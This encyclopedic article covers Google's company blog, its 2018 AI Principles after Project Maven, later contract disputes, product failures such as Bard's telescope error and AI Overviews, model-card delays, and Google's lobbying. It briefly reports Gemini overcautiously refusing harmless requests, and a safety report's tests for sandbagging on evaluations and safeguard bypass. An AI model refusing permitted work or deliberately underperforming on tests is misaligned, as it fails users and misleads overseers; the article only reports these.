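# Google's company blog on AI: The Keyword's AI section, its product and policy posts, and the AI Principles

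## The company blog and the 2018 AI Principles, 2016 to 2024

News from Google is Google's official blog. The company launched it as The Keyword at the end of September 2016 and renamed it in July 2026. Google uses it to announce products, argue for laws it wants governments to pass, and publish essays by its executives. Posts on artificial intelligence have their own section. In June 2018 Google published its AI Principles on the blog. These were its rules for its own AI work, along with a list of four kinds of AI it promised not to build.

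Google explained in its launch post, *The Keyword*, that it was merging 19 blogs and that the name referred to its origins in search. It kept separate blogs for advertisers and developers, according to its *About the Keyword*, and TechSupportAlert listed the Google Research blog among those that remained on their own sites. Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, also has its own blog. Broadly, the research blogs carry technical accounts of models and papers, while The Keyword covers them for customers, journalists and officials.

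Google says hundreds of its engineers and product managers write for the blog. Senior people write the opinion pieces: Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet; Kent Walker, who runs global affairs; James Manyika, who works on technology and society; and Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind. Hassabis signed older posts as the laboratory's chief executive. In August 2026 he gave up that title to become chair of Google DeepMind and Alphabet's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*), and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations.

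Payne (2026) complained in *Google quietly rebrands ‘The Keyword’ to the new, generic ‘News from Google’* that the new name suits a press-release site, which is a fair description of what the blog has always been.

### Project Maven and the staff letter

The AI Principles grew out of a dispute over a military contract. In September 2017 Google Cloud, the division that rents computing power and AI tools to other organisations, took on work for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Employees began arguing about it widely in early 2018, after details circulated on an internal mailing list. About a week later, Conger and Cameron (2018) made the contract public in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, published on the news site Gizmodo.

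Google defended the work as modest. A spokeswoman said in BloombergQuint's *Google AI Used by Pentagon Drone Project in Rare Test* that Google was supplying programming interfaces to TensorFlow, its machine-learning software, for use on unclassified data. She said the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only".

Many employees did not accept this. By 4 April more than 3,100 had signed a letter to Pichai, Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in the New York Times article *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*. Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* reproduces the full letter. Diane Greene, then head of Google Cloud, had assured employees that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories replied that this ruled out only "a narrow set of direct applications", and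 that once Google had delivered the software, the military could easily use it to help with those tasks. They wanted Google to cancel the project and publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology".

In May, Fortune (2018) cited a Gizmodo report that about a dozen employees had resigned. On 1 June, Greene told staff that Google would finish the contract, which ran into 2019, but would not renew it. The Next Web's *Google to abandon Project Maven after government contract ends* (2018) attributed the decision to the backlash. Pichai published the principles on 7 June.

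The signatories wanted a policy that kept Google out of warfare technology altogether. Pichai announced a narrower one that ruled out weapons, and he promised more work with the military in other fields.

### What Pichai published on 7 June 2018

Google ran Pichai's post under the title *AI at Google: our principles*. Pichai called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Seven objectives come first, and Google undertook to assess its AI applications against them:

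1. Be socially beneficial. Google would go ahead where it believed the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks.
2. Avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, particularly over characteristics such as race, gender, income or belief.
3. Be built and tested for safety, with monitoring after release "in appropriate cases".
4. Be accountable to people, through feedback, explanation, appeal and human control.
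5. Incorporate privacy design principles, including notice and consent.
6. Uphold high standards of scientific excellence, and share knowledge.
7. Be made available for uses that accord with these principles.

Then comes the list of AI applications that Google "will not design or deploy":

- technologies that cause overall harm or are likely to;
- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
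- surveillance technologies, where the surveillance violates "internationally accepted norms";
- anything whose purpose conflicts with "widely accepted principles" of human rights and international law.

Pichai added that Google would continue to work with governments and the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. He said the company would "actively look for more ways" to help.

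Each exclusion carries a qualifier, and most of the later argument over the principles is about these few words.

The exclusion on harm covers only "overall" harm, so a technology that hurts some people can still pass if it helps others enough. Google makes that judgment itself, since where there is a material risk, it will proceed only where "we believe" that the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks", and with safety constraints. In its analysis *Google*, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 objected that the company had neither defined harm nor explained how it would balance harm to one group of users against benefit to another. As written, the exclusion is a promise to weigh benefits against risks, so an outsider who disagreed with the result could not show that Google had broken it.

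For weapons, the test is the "principal purpose or implementation". A missile guidance system clearly fails it, but a product with many uses, of which injury is a minor one, does not. The words "or implementation" widen the exclusion somewhat, since they can cover something designed for a harmless purpose but used mainly for a harmful one. The word "directly" narrows it. Payroll software and translation help an army fight, but nobody would say they directly facilitate injury. Software that helps find targets falls somewhere in between, and Pichai gave no rule for it.

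The surveillance exclusion still permits most surveillance, because it covers only the kind that violates internationally accepted norms, and states do not agree on what those norms are. Stanford CIS's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military* quotes Peter Asaro, a professor at The New School who had organised an academic letter against Maven, as saying that the norms on espionage, mass surveillance and even drone surveillance "are all contested". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2018), a digital-rights group, wanted Google to commit to a specific standard, the Necessary and Proportionate Principles, and feared that "accepted" might otherwise come to mean whatever most governments already do. ARTICLE 19 pointed out that companies often collect data for some ordinary reason and the police or an intelligence agency later demands it, so an exclusion that applies only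 when surveillance is the aim can miss such cases.

The human-rights exclusion has a similar weakness, because it depends on the technology's purpose and on principles that are "widely accepted". EFF pointed out that nobody had settled how many of those principles apply to AI.

### General tools and custom work

The seventh objective matters most to a company that sells to other organisations. Under it, Google undertook to judge the likely uses of a technology by four factors: its primary purpose and likely use, including how easily someone could adapt it to a harmful use; whether it is unique or generally available; the scale of its impact; and the nature of Google's involvement, meaning whether Google is "providing general-purpose tools, integrating tools for customers, or developing custom solutions".

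There is a reasonable argument for that last factor. A company that rents out standard computing to thousands of customers cannot follow what each of them does with it, and a customer it turns away can usually buy something similar elsewhere. Greene made the first half of this argument in a Google post published the same day, writing that Google "can not control all downstream uses of our technology". Engineers who build something to a customer's specification know what it is for and contribute skill that the customer may not be able to get otherwise, so Google's responsibility grows as its work becomes more specific to the customer.

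The same factor also favours Google selling an army a standard tool and leaving the army, or another contractor, to adapt it. Pichai did not explain how much weight each factor carries, or what happens when they conflict.

### The Maven work under the 2018 text

Google's contract to analyze drone footage for the Defense Department was the reason for the principles, so it makes a good test of them. According to the combined accounts of Google and its staff, the software detects vehicles and other objects in video from US military drones, tracks their movements and gives the results to the Defense Department, where a person reviews what the software has flagged.

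The software labels objects, and Greene wrote that "saving lives was the overarching intent". If that is right, injury is not the software's principal purpose, and Pichai's weapons exclusion would apply only if the Pentagon used the labels mainly to choose targets and if choosing targets counts as directly facilitating injury. Google might not know how the Pentagon used the labels, and Pichai's wording does not settle whether choosing targets counts.

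Maven is certainly surveillance, and the staff letter calls it "a customized AI surveillance engine". But Asaro called it contested whether military drone surveillance violates an accepted norm, so the surveillance exclusion gives no clear answer. The exclusion on international law doesn't give one either, because analysing video is not in itself an unlawful purpose. The exclusion on overall harm depends on Google's own view of the balance of benefit and harm.

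Of the four factors, ease of adaptation to a harmful use counts against the project, and it was the signatories' main point. General availability counts in its favour, since 9to5Google reported that Google was providing open-source object recognition software that its cloud customers could already get. Scale is hard to judge because the contract was limited but the military customer was very large. The fourth factor, the nature of Google's involvement, depends on facts that Google and its staff disputed. Google described standard TensorFlow interfaces, while the staff described a customised engine, and EFF read the letter as implying that Google had also lent the project its own engineers and expertise. By Google's account, it had supplied a general-purpose tool, but if the staff were right, this was custom work for a military customer, and the factor counts heavily against the project.

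So the principles do not clearly forbid the project that prompted them. Google's own reading in June 2018 was about the same. The Verge's *Google pledges not to develop AI weapons* reported that the analysis of drone footage was for "non-offensive purposes" and therefore hypothetically permitted. But a Google representative said it was too close for comfort, and that the company would probably not have become involved had it published the principles earlier. Google, then, stayed away from a second Maven contract because its managers at the time, who had just been through a staff revolt, read the principles cautiously. Other managers could read the same text less cautiously.

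### From JEDI to the advisory council

The first large test came within four months, when the Pentagon was taking bids for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. On 8 October 2018 Google announced that it would not bid. In a statement printed in Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, the company said it "couldn't be assured that it would align with our AI Principles" and that parts of the contract were beyond the government certifications it held.

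The missing certifications would have hurt the bid anyway, so JEDI is weak evidence that the principles were binding. Detrick (2018), in *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*, added that Google disliked the Pentagon's plan to give the whole contract to one company. Detrick found it unclear why the decision came only four days before the deadline, and reported that some people found Google's scruples about the Pentagon hard to reconcile with its continuing work on Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Google was still seeking defence work. Aileen Black, one of its executives, said that the company was "heavily pursuing" contracts that the Pentagon would split among several cloud suppliers (Edwards, 2018).

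Facial recognition is a better example of restraint. On 13 December 2018, Google wrote in a blog post that Google Cloud had chosen not to offer "general-purpose facial recognition APIs" until it had worked through important technology and policy questions. (An API lets a customer's own software use a service.) The post was mostly about health and conservation projects in Asia. Biometric Update's *Google Cloud pauses facial recognition offering to work out responsible use challenges* names Walker as the post's author and places Google nearer to Microsoft than to Amazon on facial recognition.

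The decision meant turning away customers in several industries who had asked for facial recognition, according to Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020). Google eventually sold a much narrower service that recognises celebrities in professionally made video. Only vetted media companies can use it, they cannot add faces to the list, and the celebrities can opt out. Google adopted these limits after it paid BSR, a non-profit consultancy on business and human rights, to assess the product, and BSR warned that customers might use it for surveillance. Facial recognition is not among the four excluded applications. Google withheld it under the looser language about technologies with multiple uses, and so went further than the list required.

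Google cancelled its external AI advisory council nine days after announcing it. Walker's (2019) *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, published on 26 March 2019, announced eight members, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson, the former diplomat William Burns and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. The council was to meet four times in 2019, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions. On 1 April a group of employees published an open letter demanding James's removal over views they called "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant", as Fortune (2019) reported. Thousands signed it, and the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti resigned from the council, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response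 to employee criticism*. On 4 April Google added a note to Walker's post saying that the council "can't function as we wanted" and that the company was ending it and "going back to the drawing board".

The council had lasted nine days. Walker had given it the task of "providing diverse perspectives" but no power to stop a project. Google promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions. It later commissioned assessments such as BSR's and, in 2020, set up a roundtable of academics and community groups that met four times a year. Google chose these advisers too, and it decided what to do with their advice.

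### Critics and the yearly reports

The lack of an outside check had been the main complaint from the start. EFF thought the principles promising and recommended that other companies consider similar ones, but regretted that Google had not committed to independent review, which left the public to rely on "the company's internal, secret processes". BloombergQuint's *What Google's AI Principles Left Out* (2018) also focused on who decides whether Google has kept its word. The Next Web's opinion piece *Google’s principles for developing AI aren’t good enough* (2018) found in the text "more wiggle room than a pair of clown pants".

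Google answered that the principles were deliberately vague and that internal review would make them precise. In Google's six-month update in December 2018, Walker described them as "intentionally high-level to allow flexibility as technology and circumstances evolve". A team of ethicists, social scientists, lawyers and others made the first assessment, senior experts from across Alphabet advised, and a council of executives handled the hardest cases. By then they had done more than 100 reviews. Past decisions serve as precedents, much as in case law, according to Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, so the general wording gains a more definite meaning over time.

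From 2019 Google also published yearly progress reports, which describe actual decisions. Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* explains why the company would publish a paper on synthetic speech but withhold the code, which others could have used to imitate people's voices. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) describes how Google Cloud's reviewers decided in 2019 against a product for judging creditworthiness, because it might treat people unequally by race or gender. They confirmed the decision in mid-2020, turned down many customers' requests for custom versions, and later paused all such custom work. The executive council also ruled in 2021 that research on large language models could continue "cautiously", but that Google should not launch any without a full review.

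These cases answer the criticism that the principles had no effect, but they are a weaker answer to the criticism that outsiders could not check how Google applied them. Google selected the examples, and the ones discussed at length in its 2019 and 2020 reports concern speech, translation, a repository of AI models, home devices, celebrity faces and deepfakes. None is a military contract, so readers could not learn from them how Google's reviewers understood "principal purpose" or "directly facilitate".

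In the 2021 report, Google mentioned changing its research review process after "a prominent researcher left". This is almost certainly Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team. She says Google fired her in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, while Google maintained that it had accepted her resignation.

### Project Nimbus

The sharpest dispute over the principles after Maven was about Project Nimbus, a cloud contract worth more than $1 billion that the Israeli government awarded to Google and Amazon in 2021. Some employees of both companies objected that the Israeli military could use the services against Palestinians. Google replied that the contract was for government ministries running ordinary work on its commercial cloud under its terms of service, and was not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence.

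That is the general-purpose side of the fourth factor. In April 2024 Time magazine reported on a draft contract under which Israel's defence ministry had its own secure entry point to Google Cloud and Google would bill it for consulting. Consulting is closer to custom work, though the draft does not establish what the ministry used the cloud for. The same month, employees held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California, and Google dismissed about 50 people. Google kept the contract, although a protest in 2018 had ended a different contract.

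The four exclusions remained in force until Google removed them in February 2025. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), the fifth yearly edition, listed them again, with a sentence that was not in Pichai's 2018 post: "As our experience in this space deepens, this list may evolve." It also reported that Google had more than doubled its reviews that year, to over 500, with particular focus on areas including government-related projects and surveillance.

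## Product announcements and their corrections, 2023 to 2026

Statements of principle are rare on the blog. Most of what Google files in the AI section is news about its products and advice on using them. Google's web feed for the section, a machine-readable list of the latest posts, held 20 items on 11 May 2026, the oldest from 2 April. By subject they divide like this:

| Subject | Posts | Examples |
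|---|---|---|
| Product news | 9 | Google Finance in Europe; a new speech model; AI Mode in Chrome |
| Tips | 4 | gardening, tidying and summer travel with Google's AI |
| Infrastructure | 3 | two new AI chips; a data centre in Austria |
| Courses and promotion | 3 | a coding course; a film competition |
| Policy | 1 | Manyika on a forum about AI and the economy |
| Safety | 0 | |

Another reader might classify one or two of these posts differently. For example, a post on Google's advertising assistant is tagged "Safety & Security", but it describes features that protect advertisers' accounts, so it counts here as product news. Twenty posts from less than six weeks also cannot represent ten years of the blog. The period included no flagship model launch and ended before Google's yearly developer conference.

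The zero should also be read with caution, because Google files much of its writing on safety under other tags. In the first half of June 2026, Google's wider technology feed included two posts on online scams, neither tagged as AI. The count therefore reflects what someone who follows only the AI section would see, mostly new features.

The hardest test of a company blog like this is explaining why a product failed in public. Google had to do this three times in sixteen months.

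### Bard and the telescope

On 6 February 2023 Pichai announced Bard, Google's answer to ChatGPT, in *An important next step on our AI journey*. He wrote that Bard would draw on the web to give "fresh, high-quality responses", and suggested using it to explain the James Webb Space Telescope's discoveries to a nine-year-old. Google's animated demonstration showed that request, and Bard's answer included the claim that the telescope had taken the very first pictures of a planet outside our solar system.

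The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope, not the James Webb Space Telescope, took the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, in 2004. The mistake probably came from misreading NASA's September 2022 announcement that Webb had photographed such a planet for the first time, which meant the first time for Webb.

Astronomers pointed out the error on Twitter, and Reuters reported it on 8 February. Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8% that day, which took about $100 billion off the company's value. The fall also reflected investors' disappointment with a Google event in Paris that day. They had hoped for a response to Microsoft, which had shown a version of its Bing search engine with OpenAI's technology the day before.

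Google told reporters that the error highlighted the importance of "a rigorous testing process", which it was starting that week with outside testers. It did not explain why nobody had checked one short answer before Google used it in an advertisement. On 21 March, two Google vice presidents, Sissie Hsiao and Eli Collins, opened Bard to the public in *Try Bard and share your feedback*. They warned that such systems can give false information confidently, and gave an example in which Bard got the scientific name of a houseplant wrong, but they did not mention the telescope error. Including one of the product's mistakes in its launch post was more candid than anything Google had published in February.

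### Gemini's pictures of people

Google added image generation to Bard on 1 February 2024 and renamed the chatbot Gemini a week later. Within three weeks, users were sharing its pictures of German soldiers from 1943, American founding fathers and popes, many of them shown as the wrong race or sex for the period. Others found that it would not draw white people when asked to. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

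The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, who then ran Search and several other products, published *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better.* He gave two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, which someone asking for football players may want, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. He promised that the company would act when it found a problem, but not that Gemini would never embarrass Google again.

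Raghavan identified a design decision, gave the reason for it, and accounted for both kinds of failure that users had complained about. But "tuning" can mean several things. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, suggested to the Washington Post that Google might be adding words about ethnicity to users' requests behind the scenes, and Raghavan neither confirmed nor denied it. He also didn't explain how the feature had passed Google's internal reviews, even though users could be expected to request historical scenes.

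Critics also accused Gemini of political bias in its written answers, which Raghavan's post did not cover. Pichai made a fuller admission a few days later in a memo to employees, which Semafor published. He called some of the text and image responses "completely unacceptable" and promised structural changes and better launch procedures.

Hassabis said that month that he hoped to restore the feature within a couple of weeks. Google began restoring it six months later, on 28 August, with a newer image model and at first only for paying subscribers.

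### AI Overviews

AI Overviews are AI-generated summaries that Google shows above ordinary search results. On 14 May 2024, Liz Reid, the head of Search, announced their release to everyone in the United States in *Generative AI in Search: Let Google do the searching for you*. Within days people were posting screenshots of absurd ones. One recommended adding glue to pizza sauce to make the cheese stick, advice that came from an old Reddit joke. Another recommended eating at least one small rock a day, which came from the satirical newspaper The Onion. Google first responded that these were very uncommon queries and did not represent most people's experience.

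Reid gave a longer account on 30 May, in *AI Overviews: About last week*. Her explanation of the rocks is the most specific in the three posts. She wrote that hardly anyone had asked Google how many rocks to eat, so there was almost no serious writing on the question, which she called a "data void". A geological software company had republished the Onion article on its website, where the system found it. For the glue, she blamed "sarcastic or troll-y content" in discussion forums. In other cases, the system had misread the language of a web page. She wrote that Google had made more than a dozen technical improvements, including better detection of nonsensical questions, less use of satire, and limits on forum posts as a source of advice.

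Reid also wrote that many of the screenshots were fake, including some showing dangerous advice on depression and smoking in pregnancy, and that some people had searched for nonsense to cause errors. Both points were fair, but neither excuses the summary about glue, which was real and repeated a joke that the product should have recognised. Reid explained that Google had tested the product with samples of typical queries, which may explain why it missed strange ones.

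Reid's main figure was that overviews broke Google's content policies on fewer than one in seven million distinct queries. Those policies cover things like hateful or dangerous material, and a summary can be wrong without breaking them. Readers wanted to know how often the overviews were wrong, but Reid gave no figure for that. She also didn't address people who wanted to switch the feature off altogether.

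### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing model card

By 2025 the main complaint was about a model card Google had not published. A model card gives a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Google DeepMind also has a framework for the most severe risks, first published in May 2024. The main steps in the current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), are to name the levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards, test models for those levels, and prepare safeguards in advance. Google DeepMind publishes the full results in safety reports and summarises them in the model cards. Outsiders need these documents to check a launch post's assurances about safety.

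Kavukcuoglu announced Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 in *Gemini 2.5: Our most intelligent AI model*. Within days anyone could use it for free in the Gemini app, but it had no model card. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought Google had broken promises made to the US government and at an international summit. Google and other companies had promised the US government in July 2023 that they would publish reports on all significant new models they released to the public.

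Google defended itself by saying the release was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had tested the model for safety and would publish the card when it made the model generally available. But Google published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the announcement, while the model was still a preview. Outside experts complained to TechCrunch that the card lacked detail and did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework.

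The 9 May version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that Google would publish one detailed technical report per model family, after the family became generally available. General availability came on 17 June, twelve weeks after the first release, and the report, *Gemini 2.5*, appeared that month.

On 29 August Time published an open letter signed by 60 British parliamentarians and organised by PauseAI, a campaign group. The signatories accused Google of violating the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They asked it to define "deployment" in the ordinary sense, to set a timetable for its safety reports, and to name the government bodies and other outsiders that test each model. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined Gemini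 2.5.

The Seoul text includes a request for public transparency but no deadline for a model card, so lateness is harder to prove under it than under the 2023 promise. On that promise, the critics had a much stronger case than Google, because a free app open to everyone is a public release, whatever the company calls it. There is a sensible argument for early trials, since users find faults that testers miss. A card written too soon will be out of date, but that is a reason to revise it, as Google already does with its cards, rather than to delay it.

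Google handled its next big launch, Gemini 3 Pro, better. It released the model on 18 November 2025, and Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists the model's card under the same date. In the safety paragraph of *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Google wrote that it had tested this model more thoroughly than any before it. It named the AI Security Institute and several private firms as outside evaluators, much as the parliamentarians had asked. The paragraph doesn't include test results, which readers have to look up in the model card.

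Google used numbers more freely elsewhere in the post. It reported that Gemini 3 Pro "significantly outperforms 2.5 Pro on every major AI benchmark", an easy comparison because 2.5 Pro was Google's own older model. It then concluded from a record 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual questions, that the model solves problems in many fields "with a high degree of reliability", though a model with a record score can still get many answers wrong.

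### The launch of Gemini 4 Argon

Google launched its next flagship model in two stages. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced it in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September 2026, when only a small group of testers had access. The testers were concentrating on defence against cyberattacks, according to Schenck (2026) in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*. Kavukcuoglu announced the general release on 13 October in a second post, subtitled *Built to solve your hardest problems*. Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), described the release as an attempt to regain ground after months of delays.

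According to the summary in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), the performance claims in the October post consist of rankings and results from Google's own teams. Google said Argon ranked first on the Vals Index, an outside measure of performance in fields such as finance, law and coding. It also reported that engineers who used Argon in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, submitted over 35% more agent-written code and had to withdraw nearly a third less. Google said the Chrome team finished months of restructuring in weeks, and a quantum chemistry package ran 2.3 times as fast after Argon worked on it.

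Outsiders can check a ranking, and could check the chemistry package because its code is public, but they cannot check the figure for Google's engineers. That figure also measures how much code people submitted, not how useful it was, and the engineers who adopt a new tool first may differ from the rest. Corpas (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon devuelve a Google a la pelea por la IA*, reported that some Google employees had doubts about how well Argon performed in practice.

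Google wrote that Argon outperformed "other frontier models" but named them only in a chart. The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an audit by a machine-run news site, counted 19 tests in the chart. Argon led on 13, tied for first on one and trailed on five. Google measured Argon's score itself on ten of the 19. The headline claim was true on the Vals Index, where Argon came first with 68.90, but the runner-up, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, was close behind at 67.04 and does not appear in Google's chart.

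Independent testing produced similar results. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had access to the model before its general release and published its results on 30 September in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Argon scored 53 on the firm's overall index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. It ranked first on a test of office automation and fourth on a test of command-line work, behind two Claude models and Astra.

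Artificial Analysis takes the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly and calculates a "hallucination rate", the share it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. Argon's rate was 15% and Astra's was 51%, but Argon also answered fewer questions correctly, 50% against 63%. Out of 100 questions, Argon would give about 50 right answers and 8 wrong ones and decline 42, while Astra would give about 63 right answers and 19 wrong ones and decline 18. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do to the user.

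Argon looked cheap at Google's introductory rate of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). A task in the index cost $1.99, against $3.26 for Astra, even though Argon used more than twice as many output tokens per task. At the standard rate, which applied after 30 November, the same task costs $3.98 with Argon.

Google described its approach to safety in a separate post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published two hours after the launch post. Google gave only the launch post the AI tag, so a reader of the AI section would have seen the performance claims but not the safety post.

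The supporting documents were much longer than the short card of April 2025. Argon's model card is dated 13 October, the day of general release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and reports tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for cyberattacks and for harmful manipulation, with independent testing in each area. Other chapters cover attempts to bypass the model's safeguards and the risk that people lose control of it. Google DeepMind also looked for signs that the model recognised tests and deliberately did badly on them. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though Argon was automating some parts of it. Google DeepMind decided which results to publish and wrote the conclusions.

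On 28 October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Argon's successor first on a new version of the index, with a score of 59 that is not comparable with Argon's earlier 53. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Google's next model, its fourth release in seven weeks, third behind new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A Google post that claims to lead the field can therefore be out of date within a month, even if it was accurate when published.

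Selected users had been able to try Carbon since late October, but Google DeepMind's index of model cards has no card for it in a version whose newest entry is from 5 November. Google could reply that a limited trial is not a public release, and that argument is stronger for Carbon than it was for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which anyone could use. Google still has not adopted the definition of deployment that the parliamentarians asked for.

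## What Google asks of governments, 2023 to 2026

The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro was about voluntary promises, which Google could interpret for itself. A law could define deployment and set a deadline for a model card, and Google has long said it wants AI laws. Pichai argued in the Financial Times in January 2020 that AI was too important not to regulate. He asked for rules that weigh possible harms against social benefits and build on existing law.

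### Walker's agenda of May 2023

Walker has written the main policy posts since then. In *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress*, Walker (2023) introduced Google's white paper, *A Policy Agenda for Responsible Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, and grouped the company's requests under opportunity, responsibility and security. Under opportunity, he asked for public research, worker retraining, and privacy laws that still let data cross borders. Under responsibility, he asked for common technical standards, regulation in proportion to risk, and perhaps new institutions. Under security, he suggested trade controls on dangerous AI software and on organisations whose support for AI research threatened global security.

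Two months earlier the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their strongest models for six months. Walker did not name the letter, but he wrote that calls for a halt would probably fail, and that anyone who stopped would lose AI's benefits and fall behind those who carried on. The argument about falling behind applies only if some companies or countries do not keep to the pause.

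In the post, Walker named no bill for Congress to pass and no duty for the law to impose on Google. Late that year, his *An opportunity agenda for AI* urged governments to "widen the aperture" beyond harms. He became more specific when states began writing their own laws. In June 2024, with proposals pending from Connecticut to California, *7 principles for getting AI regulation right* (Walker, 2024) praised the federal government's approach and pointed to five bills in Congress.

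### The AI Action Plan comments of March 2025

In February 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on a planned AI Action Plan. Google briefly summarized its response on The Keyword, but its reasons are in the full filing, *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), dated 13 March. Google complained in the filing that policymakers had for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". Five of its demands are most relevant here.

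Google wanted federal preemption of state laws on frontier models, the most capable ones. It argued that fragmented rules would slow development and that national security is a federal matter. The second reason is a good one, since a model released in one state is available in all of them, and states have no intelligence agencies to help assess it. Preemption would also save Google the cost of complying with many state laws. Google would gain more if Congress put little in their place, an outcome its rival Anthropic opposes. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published by Anthropic, opposes preemption unless Congress passes a law "at least as strong" as Anthropic's own proposal, and would leave states free to act on child safety and consumer protection. Anthropic's objection carries some weight because preemption would save it the same compliance costs.

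On copyright, Google wanted developers to be free to train AI on publicly available work without permission. In the United States they would rely on fair use, a doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying, and elsewhere on exceptions for text and data mining. Google said that training does not significantly affect rights holders and that negotiating licences is slow and unpredictable. Not needing licences would also save Google a very large amount of money.

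Google repeated the fair-use argument in a later paper and added that website owners can opt out through a machine-readable tag. Gondwe (2026), a journalism scholar, replied in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* that an opt-out offers "the same formal choice to parties with very different power". A large publisher has lawyers and engineers, while a freelance journalist may never learn that a developer has used her work. He also described a local newsroom that loses readers and advertising because chatbots summarise its reporting without clearly copying any one article. Google wants copyright law to focus on whether an output copies a work, and that test would not cover the newsroom's loss.

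Google said it supported the security aims of export controls but wanted the controls to be "balanced". It objected mainly to the AI Diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. The rule capped sales of advanced AI chips to most countries and limited how much of their computing power big American cloud companies, including Google, could place abroad. Google said this put "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers" and asked for simpler licensing. Anthropic instead backed the rule's aims in April 2025, and asked the government to tighten parts of it and spend more on stopping smugglers. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May.

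On energy, Google called a possible shortage of new electricity the main short-term constraint on building AI infrastructure. It cited a projection that data centres' power demand for AI would rise by nearly 40 gigawatts worldwide between 2024 and 2026, and asked for quicker permits and more transmission lines, both of which it needs for its own data centres. It has since argued that data centres can lower household bills by spreading the fixed costs of the grid over more electricity. Gondwe accepts that the public may benefit, but points out that the strain on power, water and land falls on particular towns, and that the company that needs the infrastructure should not be the one measuring it. Google supports turning the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which is meant to keep data-centre costs off other customers' bills, into federal law. That would make the pledge enforceable, but someone independent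 would still have to measure the costs.

Google wanted liability for each step to fall on whoever has the most control over it. It argued that developers should not be liable for "misuse by customers or end users", because they often cannot see what a customer does with a model. Greene had made the same point about cloud tools in 2018. The rule would protect Google more when it sells models to other businesses than when it runs the product itself, as with the Gemini app.

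Gondwe's criticism of relying on existing law applies to this demand, though he does not discuss it directly. Several companies, data sources and human decisions can together lead an AI system to cause harm, so an injured person may be unable to show who controlled the step that caused it. Developers also control some things that customers cannot, such as whether to train the model to refuse requests for help with a weapon.

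In the same filing, Google opposed broad disclosure laws and recommended model cards instead, calling them "already an industry norm". Twelve days later, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card.

### Signing the European code

Google had also asked the US government to discourage foreign governments from restricting AI. But in July 2025 it agreed to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that Meta was the only American technology giant that had refused to sign.

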